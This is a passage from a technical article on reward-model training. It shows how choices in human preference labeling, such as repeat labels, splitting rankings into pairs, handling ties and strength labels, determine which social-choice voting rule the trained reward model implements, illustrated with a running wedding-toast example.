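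A useful reward model can't do that, since it has to score toasts for weddings it has never seen. It learns features such as teasing and warmth, and gives them similar value across all thousand prompts. If it treats the prompts as equivalent, the total loss depends only on the pooled shares, which are close to 0.6, 0.6 and 1.0. The result is again the population's Borda count, so B wins.

Developers also take steps to keep a model from memorizing individual labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* advises a single pass through the data because reward models overfit quickly, and it treats 68–75% accuracy on held-out pairs as good. A model that reproduced every recorded label would score far higher on its training data. The one-label theorem becomes a less accurate description of a reward model as the model generalizes more.

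Pooling happens even when each prompt has only two responses, too few on their own to produce a cycle or a Condorcet winner. One prompt may compare a teasing response with a conventional one, and another a conventional response with a clumsy one. The network's shared parameters combine these comparisons into one election. How completely they do so depends on which prompts the network treats as alike, and no theorem covers partial pooling. A real model probably falls between the two extremes, closer to Borda for common kinds of request and closer to following individual labels for unusual ones.

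The same reasoning applies to majority labels. With three annotators on each of a thousand similar prompts, the pooled shares are near 0.648 and B still wins, as in the first table of this section. On an individual prompt, however, three annotators already make A the most likely winner. The rule a protocol implements therefore also depends on how the model generalizes.

### Spending a fixed budget

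Suppose a developer can afford 30,000 labels. That buys one label on each of 30,000 pairs, or five on each of 6,000. If the training data contain equal numbers of the three toast comparisons, and the model pools across similar prompts, the options look like this:

| Protocol | Pairs judged | Pairs used in training | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label per pair | 30,000 | 30,000 | B |
| Three labels, majority label | 10,000 | 10,000 | B |
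| Three labels, unanimous pairs only | 10,000 | 5,200 | A |
| Five labels, all kept | 6,000 | 6,000 | B |
| Five labels, majority label | 6,000 | 6,000 | A |

The protocols that favor A use the fewest pairs. The unanimity filter requires especially many labels for contested pairs, almost 11 for each A–B pair that survives.

Whether the loss of variety matters depends partly on why annotators disagree. If they are noisy observers of a shared truth, labeling new pairs is usually a better use of the budget than relabeling the same ones. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) compares ways of using human ratings to rank systems. At equal cost, rating n documents once gave consistently more stable rankings than rating half as many twice. If the √m result held exactly for groups as small as five, combining 30,000 labels into 6,000 majority labels would make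 them worth only about 13,400 individual labels.

Very noisy labels can reverse this. In *Quantity vs Quality*, Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022) added controlled amounts of error to the labels of handwritten digits and spent a fixed budget either on labeling new images or on relabeling old ones. Relabeling became increasingly important as the error rate rose. Because digits have correct answers, this result supports repeat labels for removing mistakes but has no bearing on differences in taste.

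When annotators differ systematically, recent evaluation studies favor more judges. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) fixes a budget of 2,500 ratings and finds that the best split between items and raters depends on the metric, with up to 100 raters per item sometimes worthwhile. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounts for each rater bringing the same habits to many items. This raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 on DICES, a set of safety ratings of chatbot conversations, and from 9 to 20 on a toxicity dataset. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) finds a similar pattern with AI judges, where adding a third judge stabilized a ranking more than doubling the number of test items did. With too few judges, no number of items was enough to reach a given level of stability.

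These studies support repeat labels in training less strongly than they appear to. They measure how reliably a test ranks a handful of systems, whereas a reward model has to learn about a huge range of responses and needs variety. In the last two studies, the benefit comes from having more people or models in the pool. A developer can get that benefit with one label per pair by spreading 30,000 pairs over 300 annotators instead of 30.

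More pairs don't always help either. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a small starting set barely improved the reward model. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 290,000 curated pairs beat the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. People verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, and an automatic process curated the rest. This is good evidence for checking labels, but the project didn't compare one label per pair with five at equal cost. None of the studies above makes that comparison for a reward model and also tracks the resulting voting rule, so the choice still rests on indirect evidence.

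Developers can also get more from a budget by choosing more informative pairs. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) notes that developers commonly generate a few responses per prompt and label either one pair or every pair. It proposes generating a larger pool and labeling only a selected subset. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025), Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos simulated 100 items with hidden true values. Their best method works in rounds like a chess tournament, pairing items whose results so far make the outcome hard to predict. It needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while random pairing with a Bradley-Terry fit needed more than 17,500 to beat it.

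Both papers assume that each item has one true value, in which case the choice of pairs affects only efficiency. When annotators want different things, the choice of pairs can also change the winner. A method that selects pairs with uncertain outcomes would soon stop comparing B with C, since B always wins, and A comes first once those comparisons are rare enough. A developer could adopt such a method just to save money and change the reward model's top choice from the compromise toast to the majority's favorite.

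### Changing the loss instead of buying labels

If repeat labels are too expensive, a different loss might recover majorities from single ones. An and colleagues propose two. Write y = 1 if the annotator picks the first response and y = −1 otherwise, and let Δ be the first response's score minus the second's. Their Soft Copeland loss is

$$-y\,s(\Delta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta^2, \qquad s(\Delta) = \tanh\!\big[b\,(\sigma(\Delta/\tau) - \tfrac12)\big]$$

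Here s is an S-shaped curve that flattens when the gap is large, b (β in the paper) and τ control how sharply it bends, and λ penalizes large gaps. The flattening is meant to copy the Copeland rule, which does not depend on margins, because widening the gap gains almost nothing once a pair is clearly in the right order.

Averaged over annotators, however, the first term becomes −(2p − 1)s(Δ), so its weight depends on the size of the majority even though the curve ignores the size of the score gap. A 60–40 pair gets a weight of 0.2 and a unanimous pair gets a weight of 1, whereas the Copeland rule would treat them equally.

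If λ is tiny and s is almost a step function, the loss adds up the weighted pairs that the scores put in the wrong order. Minimizing that total is the Kemeny rule, which chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual labels. For the toasts, the order A, B, C contradicts 40% of the labels on A–B and 40% on A–C, for a total of 0.8. The order B, A, C contradicts 60% and 40%, for a total of 1.0, so A wins.

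A large λ keeps the gaps small, and s is nearly linear over small gaps. The best scores are then proportional to the Borda counts, shifted by a constant, so B wins. With τ = 1, b = 4 and all pairs equally common, the winner changes at λ ≈ 0.37. So λ, which looks like an ordinary regularization setting, determines which of two voting rules applies.

An and colleagues prove two theorems about this loss, but neither shows what it does with three or more responses. The first shows that on a single pair, the response most annotators prefer gets the higher fitted score, which is also true of the Bradley-Terry loss. The second shows that a smoothed count of wins approaches the Copeland count, but it counts wins by fitted scores rather than annotators' votes. The response with the highest score therefore beats all the others, and the theorem would hold whether that response was A or B.

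Their other proposal, the Soft Kemeny loss, is σ(−yΔ/τ), a smooth version of the count of labels that the scores contradict. With free scores and no penalty, it ranks A first once the gaps between scores have grown enough. But at the start of training, when all scores are equal, the loss pushes B's score up twice as strongly as A's, so stopping early may still leave B first.

An and colleagues generated artificial preferences over five, seven or nine responses. Soft Copeland found the Copeland winner when majorities were clear but was less reliable near ties. The Bradley-Terry loss often missed that winner. This fits the analysis above, because the Kemeny and Copeland rules both put a Condorcet winner first when one exists. The experiments used no language data, and each response had its own free score rather than one computed from shared parameters. The paper lists large annotation projects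 as future work.

So a loss can recover the population's majority from single labels if the model is trained on enough of them for comparisons it treats as the same. Pooled together, the labels show that p is 0.6, and a sufficiently sharp loss can then favor A. No loss can reliably recover the majority from one label on an isolated prompt, because 40% of the time that label is for B.

Pooling single labels can also produce a different winner than taking the majority of repeat labels on each pair. Suppose a reward model can't distinguish two kinds of wedding. At the first kind, which makes up two thirds of the weddings, 55% of annotators prefer the teasing toast to the conventional one. At the second kind, only 10% do. The teasing toast therefore gets 40% of all single labels, so both of the new losses would rank the conventional toast first in this two-way contest. If large groups judged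 each pair and the developer kept only the majority labels, two thirds of those labels would favor the teasing toast, and it would win. The developer has to buy repeat labels to count the majority at each wedding.

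## Ranking several responses at once

A developer can also get more from each annotator by showing several responses to a prompt together and asking for a ranking. The Bradley-Terry loss accepts only pairs, so developers usually split each ranking into pairwise labels, as Halpern and colleagues note. They can do this in several ways, and each one counts the same annotators' opinions by a different rule. Suppose every annotator ranks all three wedding toasts:

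| Pairs kept from each ranking | From A over B over C (60%) | From B over C over A (40%) | Winner | Support A needs to win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | A over B, A over C, B over C | B over C, B over A, C over A | B | More than 66.7% |
| Favorite against a random other | A over B or A over C | B over C or B over A | A | More than 50% |
| Best against worst | A over C | B over A | B | Nearly 100% |

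(As with repeat labels, the toast calculations in this section are original derivations that rest on published theorems.)

### Every pair

A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs. The first-place response wins K − 1 of them, the second-place response wins K − 2, and the last-place response wins none. These are the points a standard Borda count awards. Every ranking contains each pair once, so all pairs are equally common and the Borda theorem applies. B wins by 0.7 to 0.6, as it does with pooled single labels.

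A developer could avoid the split and fit the whole ranking with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to longer lists. The model treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the annotator picks a favorite with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where r is the response's score, then picks the next from those left, and so on. For the toasts, the best fit puts B about 0.49 above A and C about 0.80 below A. B still wins, but the rule differs slightly from Borda because A would need about 69% support to win instead of 66.7%.

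### The favorite against a random other

Now suppose the developer keeps one pair from each ranking, the annotator's favorite and a randomly chosen other response. Let s(y) be the share of annotators who rank y first. An annotator whose favorite is y produces the label "y beats z" with probability 1/(K − 1), because z is one of K − 1 possible opponents. Across all annotators, the two possible labels on this pair therefore have frequencies

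$$\text{freq}(y \text{ beats } z) = \frac{s(y)}{K-1}, \qquad \text{freq}(z \text{ beats } y) = \frac{s(z)}{K-1}$$

Among the labels on this pair, the share that favor y is

$$\frac{s(y)}{s(y)+s(z)} = \sigma\big(\log s(y) - \log s(z)\big)$$

The right-hand side is the Bradley-Terry formula with scores r(y) = log s(y). The loss on a pair is lowest when the predicted share equals the recorded share, and these scores achieve that on every pair. The only other scores that fit as well differ from these by the same constant for every response. The fitted reward is therefore the logarithm of the share of first places, up to that constant, so it ranks responses by plurality.

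A scores log 0.6 and B scores log 0.4, so A leads by 0.41. C is nobody's favorite, so its score keeps falling until a penalty or the end of training stops it.

The result is a special case of a theorem that Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* A Bradley-Terry model can reproduce a dataset's preferences exactly if and only if each response y can be given a positive number h(y) such that, for every pair, the ratio of "y beats z" labels to "z beats y" labels is h(y)/h(z). In this case, h(y) is y's share of first places.

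A well-known weakness of plurality is that similar candidates split the vote. If annotators see two equally good teasing toasts, each may get 30% of first places, and B wins with 40%. Copies of A hurt A here by competing with it, whereas under the Borda count extra copies of B hurt B by making C rarer.

Plurality also uses information that pairwise labels lack. Suppose half the annotators rank A over B over C and the other half rank C over B over A. Every win probability is 50%, and B is nobody's favorite. If instead all six possible rankings are equally common, every win probability is still 50%, but B is the favorite of a third of the annotators. Asking annotators to pick a favorite among the three can distinguish these populations, while ordinary pairwise labels cannot, however many are collected. This also makes such questions useful for identifying groups of annotators.

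### Best against worst

Some developers use only the first and last responses in each ranking, since that contrast should be the clearest. The 60% who enjoy teasing then contribute "A over C", the other 40% contribute "B over A", and no one contributes a comparison of B with C.

B beats A in every recorded comparison between them, and A beats C in every recorded comparison between them, so the fitted model ranks B over A over C. The 60% of annotators who prefer A to B contribute no labels comparing those two responses. Adding more of these annotators wouldn't change the ranking, because they would supply more labels for A over C. With free scores and a weak penalty on large ones, B comes first even if 90% of annotators prefer A.

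A strong penalty or very early stopping makes the rule more moderate. Scores are then roughly proportional to first places minus last places, which gives A 0.2, B 0.4 and C −0.6. With three responses, this is the Borda count on a different scale. B still wins when A has 60% support, but A would win with 90%.

The uneven sampling in earlier sections changed how often each pair appeared, but the labels on a pair still reflected its win probability. Here they no longer do, because the annotator's ranking determines which pair enters the data. Annotators prefer A to B 60% of the time, yet A wins none of the recorded A–B comparisons. Recording only the comparison between the annotator's favorite and a random other response causes a similar distortion. A then wins all of its recorded comparisons with C, although annotators prefer A to C only 60% of the time.

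### Why the choice can look harmless

Statisticians call splitting rankings into pairs "rank-breaking", and they usually judge it by whether it recovers the true scores, assuming one set of true scores exists. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) describes a condition from earlier work for rankings that follow the Plackett-Luce model. If a rank-breaking method compares the response in some position with any lower one, it must compare it with all the lower ones and weight those pairs equally. Otherwise the estimates can stay wrong however much data there is.

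Using every pair passes this test. Pairing the favorite with a random other response also passes, because each lower response is equally likely to be chosen. Pairing the best response with the worst fails because it skips the middle positions. *Learning from Comparisons and Choices* (2017) reports that splitting complete rankings into all their pairs gives error bounds comparable to those for fitting the rankings whole.

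Under this model, the first two conversions recover the same scores, so the choice between them depends on cost and accuracy. But the rankings of the toasts don't fit the model. No annotator ranks C first, so Plackett-Luce predicts that A always beats C, yet 40% of annotators rank C above A. When annotators want different things, the two conversions produce different winners.

### How many responses to show

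The plurality result assumes that every annotator sees all the candidates, but in practice a developer samples only a few responses for each prompt. The UltraFeedback dataset, for example, has about 64,000 prompts with four responses each, which OpenAI's GPT-4 scored. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes a processed version that pairs the highest-scoring response with a random one of the other three. Developers used this version to train the open model Zephyr-7B-β.

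To see how the number of responses matters, suppose a developer draws N toasts at random for each wedding, with the three kinds equally common. An annotator picks a favorite, and the developer pairs it with a random other toast from the same set. If the reward model treats all toasts of one kind alike, and pairs of the same kind are dropped, the best fit gives:

| Toasts shown | A's score minus B's | Winner |
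|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.31 | B |
| 3 | −0.05 | B |
| 4 | +0.12 | A |
| 8 | +0.35 | A |
| Very many | +0.41 | A |

With two toasts per set, this is ordinary pairwise labeling, so the rule is Borda. As the sets grow, each one is more likely to contain all three kinds, and the rule approaches plurality. The winner changes when the set size goes from three toasts to four. A developer might increase N just to find better responses and end up training on the majority's favorite instead of the compromise.

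UltraFeedback shows four responses, but it used a single AI judge rather than two camps of 60% and 40%. The calculation applies only to the extent that the judge's choices vary across similar prompts.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider et al., 2026) compares several ways of choosing a pair from a pool of responses written by 30 language models. A random pair requires judging two responses per prompt, and UltraFeedback's method requires four. Finding the best and worst requires judging the whole pool. Another method pairs responses from a large and a small model of the same family and assumes the large model's is better, so it needs no judging and gives annotators no vote on those pairs. Developers used this method in training Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, two open models.

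Their own methods use a partly trained reward model to predict the best and worst responses, then ask a judge to compare those two. This order matters for the voting rule because if the reward model selects A and B before anyone states a preference, 60% of the resulting labels favor A. The method can still change how often each pair appears, but it doesn't reverse the majority on a pair, which can happen when pairs are made from the top and bottom of each annotator's own ranking.

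### InstructGPT's rankings

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI had contractors rank between four and nine responses per prompt for InstructGPT. The contractors first rated each response from 1 to 7, then put the responses in order. They could mark ties, which the researchers dropped. A ranking of four responses gives 6 pairs, and a ranking of nine gives 36. In a ranking of nine, the 8 comparisons between neighbors determine the other 28.

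At first the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset and treated them as separate examples. The reward model overfit after a single pass, because each response from a ranking of nine appeared in eight training examples. They then put all the pairs from a prompt in the same batch. Each batch contained 64 prompts, so it held up to 2,304 pairs.

They also divided the loss on each prompt by its number of pairs. Lambert explains that prompts with more responses would otherwise dominate the loss because they produce more pairs. A ranking of nine responses produces 36 pairs, so it would have six times the weight of a ranking of four, which produces 6. Dividing the loss therefore changes how much each person's opinion counts, while keeping pairs together mainly reduces overfitting.

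Dividing by the number of pairs doesn't affect the winner if everyone ranks the same number of responses, but it can when that number varies with people's preferences. Suppose the annotators who like teasing rank nine toasts each, perhaps because they work faster, and the others rank four. The toasts are drawn at random from the same three kinds, and the reward model gives all toasts of the same kind the same score. Each ranking of nine produces 36 pairs, and each ranking of four produces 6. If the developer weights all pairs equally, the first group's weight is 0.6 × 36 = 21.6 and the second's is 0.4 × 6 = 2.4. The labels then favor A over B 90% of the time, and A wins. InstructGPT's weighting counts each ranking once, so the share returns to 60% and B wins.

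Both choices can give some people more influence than others. Weighting each ranking equally is closer to one person, one vote, although someone who ranks many prompts still votes many times. Weighting each pair equally favors people who supplied more comparisons. InstructGPT's researchers chose their weighting to prevent overfitting, and the paper doesn't discuss how it affects whose preferences count.

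### When one person ranks everything for a prompt

Most InstructGPT comparisons came from one contractor each. When one person ranks all the responses to a prompt, the labels on that prompt reflect only that person's order. If the prompt asks for a wedding toast, a randomly drawn person would rank A first 60% of the time and B first 40%.

Social choice theorists call this a random dictatorship. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) defines it, for AI models, as drawing one individual at random and deploying that person's ideal. The fitted reward follows the chosen person's ranking because that ranking has no cycles and supplies exactly one label per pair. Xiao and colleagues' one-label theorem guarantees that free scores reproduce the ranking under those conditions.

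When three people judged one pair each, their labels sometimes formed a cycle and left C tied with B. When one person ranks all three responses, the ranking also gives a label for each pair, but those labels can't form a cycle. A, the population's Condorcet winner, then comes first 60% of the time instead of 36%.

A random dictatorship has some appeal because it gives the minority its favorite in proportion to its size, whereas a fixed rule gives the same group its way on every wedding. It also removes the incentive to lie, since the person whose ranking decides the result can only lose by misreporting it. The philosopher Allan Gibbard published the classic result on this in 1977. As *Algorithmic Impact* summarizes it, when people may hold any preferences over the outcomes, random dictatorships are the only procedures that give nobody a reason to lie.

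The drawback is that one person's mild preference can override another's strong one. *Algorithmic Impact* finds that a random dictatorship can follow the weak preferences of a majority, leaving a minority much worse off. On its four datasets, the loss in overall welfare was smaller where the average majority was more lopsided. For wedding toasts, another problem is that the lottery picks an annotator without considering what the couple would like.

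The lottery disappears if the developer pools many rankings on each prompt. With five rankings, A comes first under Borda only if at least four of the five people prefer it, which happens about 34% of the time. As the number of rankings grows, B becomes almost certain to win.

It also disappears when the reward model generalizes. As with single labels, a model that treats similar wedding prompts alike learns from the pooled shares, so it favors B at every wedding instead of favoring A at 60% of them. The labels on each prompt therefore follow a random dictatorship, but the reward model does so only to the extent that it memorizes them.

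### Choosing N when there is one true reward

In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) ask how many responses to sample when the developer pairs the best of N with another response. They assume that one true reward determines which response is best. Their result doesn't cover disagreement between annotators, so their advice is about how to learn efficiently, not whose preferences should win.

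They start with a simplified case in which the rejected response is a fresh draw from the generator. The fitted score of a response is then, up to a constant,

$$r(y) = \log \frac{\text{probability that } y \text{ is the best of } N}{\text{probability that the generator produces } y}$$

Better responses always have higher scores, so the fit recovers the true ranking. The practical versions, which take the rejected response from the same N, have no such exact formula. But if the scores are bounded, their best fits approach those of the corresponding simplified versions as N grows.

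A larger N has two opposing effects. The first is that it widens the margins, or score gaps, between responses. If one response is better than 80% of what the generator produces and another is better than 40%, each additional candidate widens the gap by about 0.69. Larger gaps are easier to learn from few examples because a small error is less likely to reverse them.

But a larger N also reduces connectivity, a measure of how well the compared pairs cover the distinctions that matter at test time. With a large N, nearly every training pair includes one of the very best responses. If the rejected response is the worst of N, almost all pairs compare a very good response with a very bad one. These pairs provide little direct evidence about responses of middling quality.

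They recommend a larger N when preference labels are scarce, and a smaller one when labels are cheap and generating responses is the main cost. In a synthetic test with at least 8,192 training pairs, N = 2 matched or beat larger values. With 131,072 pairs, it beat N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points.

They also trained reward models on UltraFeedback prompts, with an existing reward model supplying the preferences. Larger N helped when there were few training pairs. With more pairs, smaller N matched its accuracy here but never exceeded it. Training on 8,192 pairs with N = 2 gave the same accuracy as 2,048 pairs with N = 16 and needed half as many generated responses.

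A larger N can take more work when people do the judging. Pukdee and colleagues write that a knockout tournament finds the best of N with about log₂ N comparisons, or 4 for N = 16, but that is the number of rounds. The tournament needs N − 1 comparisons, or 15. At 15 comparisons each, the 2,048 pairs require 30,720, nearly four times as many as the 8,192 pairs with N = 2 require. A larger N saves labor only if people can pick a favorite from a group much faster than they can judge all those matches. This may be true of images, their example, but it is less likely for long written answers.

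They also recommend adjusting which responses the generator produces. For instance, to teach a reward model to separate harmful responses from acceptable ones, developers should include plenty of mediocre responses between the two. In their test on a safety dataset, sampling more low-scoring responses improved accuracy, while sampling more high-scoring ones reduced it substantially. But when annotators are divided, the same adjustment can change which response wins. In ordinary pairwise labeling, for example, B beats A only if the clumsy toast C makes up more than 20% of the responses.

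### More responses or more prompts

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) studied this choice for test sets in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels and used each in turn as the true reward. They then checked how well a reward model's test accuracy predicted the quality of a language model optimized against it.

With a fixed total number of responses, more responses per prompt generally worked better than more prompts, though the advantage shrank as the test set grew. The researchers then fixed the number of noisy pairwise comparisons needed to sort the responses, which is closer to a labeling budget. More responses per prompt still helped when the language model generated several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, but the benefit faded quickly on a small budget. They found no significant benefit when they trained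 the language model with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

Melikidze and colleagues found that their methods for collecting training data could match or beat older ones with one sixth of the labeled data and only one comparison per prompt. This suggests that a well-chosen pair can replace a ranking. Their methods favor pairs with a large predicted gap in quality, but Yang and colleagues found that pairs with small gaps worked best. The findings may differ because Yang and colleagues drew all their responses from a single model, so even their largest gaps were different in kind from those in a pool of 30 models. Both projects used AI judges, so neither measures how much time people need to rank responses or how ranking affects divided opinions.

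Sorting nine responses can take 19 pairwise comparisons, even with an efficient method. At that rate, a budget of 30,000 comparisons produces about 1,580 rankings, which contain almost 57,000 pairs. The same budget would produce single labels on 30,000 separate pairs. The rankings nearly double the number of pairs but provide far fewer independent opinions.

This matters most for unusual requests. If wedding toasts make up 1% of the prompts, the developer gets about 16 people's rankings of toasts, or 300 single labels from randomly drawn people. Suppose the reward model pools the comparisons and the three kinds are equally common. With 16 rankings, A comes first about a third of the time, because at least 11 of the 16 people happen to prefer it. With 300 single labels, A comes first only about 3% of the time. With enough data, both protocols would put the Borda winner first, but with so few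 rankers, the reward model often puts a different response first by chance.

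## Ties, strength of preference and ratings

In the protocols described so far, an annotator says only which of two responses is better. Many labeling forms allow other answers, such as marking two responses as equally good, saying how much better one is, or grading each response separately. The Bradley-Terry loss can't use these answers directly, so a developer has to decide how to convert them, and the conversion can change the winner.

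### Dropping ties or counting half-wins

Nobody in the running example is indifferent, so take three other toasts, also called A, B and C, with 100 labels on each pair:

| Pair | First toast wins | Second toast wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| B against C | 65 | 35 | 0 |
| A against C | 30 | 10 | 60 |

One option is to count each tie as half a win for each side. A then beats C by 60 to 40. The Borda counts are (0.50 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.55 for A and (0.50 + 0.65) / 2 = 0.575 for B, so B wins.

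Another option is to drop the ties. A now wins 30 of the 40 remaining A–C labels, or 75%. The pairs no longer have equal counts, so we have to solve for the best-fitting scores directly, and A comes out ahead of B by about 0.09. (This is an original derivation, not a published result, as are the other toast calculations in this section.)

Dropping ties excludes indifferent annotators, so the 40 who had a preference decide the comparison between A and C alone. But the 60 who saw no difference also gave evidence against A, because B beats C comfortably and A, in their view, doesn't. Counting each tie as half a win for each response keeps that evidence.

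Dropping ties never changes which response in a pair is ahead, so the Copeland rule would give the same result with or without them. But dropping them does change the margin, and the Borda count depends on margins.

The half-win convention fits the theory best because the Borda theorem still holds under it when ties are included. Halpern et al. and Siththaranjan et al. both use this convention. In the loss, a tie becomes two half-weight labels, one in each direction. Their combined loss is lowest when the two responses' scores are equal, so each tie pulls the scores together.

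### Forcing a choice

A developer can also forbid ties. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) proved in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* that if indifferent annotators then choose at random, their labels average out to a half-win for each response. In the example, B would win.

But people who have no preference may still have habits, such as picking the longer response. A overtakes B if it gets more than 35 of the 60 forced choices against C. If A is the longer toast and 60% of the indifferent annotators pick it for that reason, A wins. Showing the responses in random order cancels out a habit of picking the second response, but not a habit of picking the longer one.

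Annotators who are allowed to call a tie may do so to save effort. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) gave this reason in *HelpSteer2-Preference* for forcing a choice when they collected comparisons for NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset. They wanted annotators to look harder for small differences, and their data partly support this approach. Annotators had also graded each response's helpfulness on a five-point scale, and when two responses had the same grade, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. The scale was therefore too coarse to record some real preferences.

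A later step reintroduced ties, though. Three to five people compared each pair on a scale from −3 to 3 with no zero. The researchers averaged the three most similar answers and rounded the result. They dropped the 22% of pairs that rounded to zero and another 10% on which the answers were too far apart. If two people slightly prefer one response and a third slightly prefers the other, the average is a third of a point, which rounds to zero. Whenever the three answers disagree on direction, the pair is dropped for one of these two reasons, so the process works like the unanimity filter described earlier.

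### Models that predict ties

The fourth option is to replace the Bradley-Terry formula with one that gives ties their own probability. Statisticians have two standard versions, which Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, adapted to language models. Let Δ be the first response's score minus the second's. The Rao-Kupper model, from 1967, is

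$$P(\text{first wins}) = \frac{1}{1+\nu e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{(\nu^2-1)\,e^{-\Delta}}{(1+\nu e^{-\Delta})(\nu+e^{-\Delta})}$$

and the Davidson model, from 1970, is

$$P(\text{first wins}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}+2\nu e^{-\Delta/2}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu e^{-\Delta/2}}{1+e^{-\Delta}+2\nu e^{-\Delta/2}}$$

The tie parameter ν sets how common ties are. At ν = 1 in Rao-Kupper, or ν = 0 in Davidson, ties never happen and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. Two responses with equal scores tie with probability (ν − 1)/(ν + 1) under Rao-Kupper and ν/(1 + ν) under Davidson. Chen and colleagues assumed that equally good responses tie half the time, which gives ν = 3 for Rao-Kupper and ν = 1 for Davidson.

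Rao and Kupper reasoned that a judge can't perceive a difference below some threshold. In their model this threshold is log ν, so the first response wins with probability σ(Δ − log ν). Davidson wanted to keep the Bradley-Terry property that the odds of one response beating another depend only on their two scores and equal $e^{\Delta}$. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019) extends his model to choices among more than two items.

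If all pairs are equally common, Davidson's model ranks responses by the half-win Borda count for any fixed ν. Setting the derivative of its loss to zero shows that, at the best fit, each response's predicted wins plus half its predicted ties equal its actual wins plus half its actual ties. The predicted total rises with the response's score, so the two-step Borda proof applies as before. At ν = 1, the fitted scores are exactly twice the half-win scores, so B's lead over A in the example grows from 0.07 to 0.14.

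The Rao-Kupper loss doesn't reduce to half-wins in this way, so it has no such guarantee. With ν = 3, it also ranks B first, by about 0.25.

Liu, Ge and Zhu describe the smaller gaps from forced choices as a bias. If the Rao-Kupper model is true with ν = 5, a real gap of 1 is estimated as about 0.58 when indifferent annotators flip coins and the developer fits Bradley-Terry. The order of the two responses never changes. A developer could offset much of the shrinkage by raising β in the reinforcement learning stage, but could not do the same for the change caused by dropping ties.

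Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, argue that tie models are needlessly complicated. They write that predicting draws is useful in football, but a reward model only has to capture which responses people tend to prefer. They favor half-wins, which need no extra parameter. The result about Davidson's model supports this choice for ranking responses.

Tie models are still in use. *Reward Lightning* (2026) uses one to train a reward model for generated video, because plain Bradley-Terry often gives tied videos quite different scores. It sets the tie parameter to 5, which under the Rao-Kupper formula means that two equally good videos tie two thirds of the time.

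### Experiments with ties

Chen and colleagues tested adding ties to the training data for Chinese-to-English translation. A model wrote 32 translations of each sentence, and an automatic metric scored them. The best and worst translations made a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores made a tied pair, which gave about 16,000 pairs of each kind. Ordinary direct preference optimization did worse when they added the tied pairs and labeled the slightly higher-scoring translation as the winner. With the Rao-Kupper or Davidson formula, adding the tied pairs did not hurt performance, and the trained model stayed closer to its starting point.

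Leaving out ties made the model worse at scoring nearly equal translations, a problem that translation quality alone doesn't show. On new tied pairs, the model trained only on clear pairs gave score gaps that averaged close to zero but had a standard deviation of about 13, so it strongly favored one translation over the other, in no consistent direction. Training with ties under the Rao-Kupper formula cut the standard deviation to 1.3. It also raised the share of ties correctly classified from 33% to 72%, but lowered the share of clear pairs correctly classified from 87% to 75%.

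Liu, Pan and colleagues trained two small models on 32,768 pairs and varied the share of ties, which they counted as half-wins. A larger reward model supplied the labels. They report that some ties help. On held-out pairs from the same dataset, the gain was about one or two percentage points. On RewardBench, a public test of whether reward models prefer the better of two responses, the results were mixed:

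| Share of ties in training | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.6% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 76.7% | 84.9% |
| 50% | 75.5% | 82.8% |
| 75% | 77.5% | 82.4% |
| 100% | 44.2% | 49.3% |

Most of these differences are no larger than the variation between training runs. A model could learn almost as well when three quarters of its labels were ties, even though the total number of pairs was fixed and each tie took the place of a clear preference. A developer who drops ties usually doesn't replace them, and so has less data.

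Liu, Ge and Zhu used two large language models to mark ties in a public dataset of more than 160,000 comparisons. One marked 847 and the other 3,553, so the number of ties depends heavily on which model marks them. Models trained with the Rao-Kupper formula beat ordinary ones more often as the share of tied pairs in the training data rose.

None of these experiments directly compares dropping ties with counting them as half-wins on the same labels. In all of them, software decided what counted as a tie, and each used a single standard of quality. They show how ties affect accuracy, but not how often dropping ties changes the winner when people want different things.

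### How much better

Many forms ask annotators whether the preferred response is "slightly better", "better" or "significantly better". Developers use these answers in several ways:

- **Margin.** The loss becomes −log σ(Δ − m), where Δ is the chosen response's lead and m is larger for stronger preferences. The chosen response then has to lead by more before the loss gets small. Llama 2's developers introduced this version.
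- **Soft target.** A slight preference counts as, say, 75% of a vote for one response and 25% for the other, and a strong preference as 95% and 5%.
- **Scaled loss.** The developer multiplies the ordinary loss by 1, 2 or 3, according to strength. Wang and colleagues, who introduced this version, note that it amounts to repeating strong preferences in the data.
- **Filter.** The developer keeps the strong preferences and discards the rest, as Llama 3's developers did.

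To see whose votes each method amplifies, suppose the only candidates are the teasing toast A and the conventional toast B from the running example. The 60% find A slightly better, and the 40% find B significantly better. B wins if, starting from equal scores, a "significantly better" label moves the scores more than 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 times as much as a "slightly better" label.

| Use of the strength label | Pull of a strong label relative to a slight one | Winner |
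|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 1 | A, by 0.41 |
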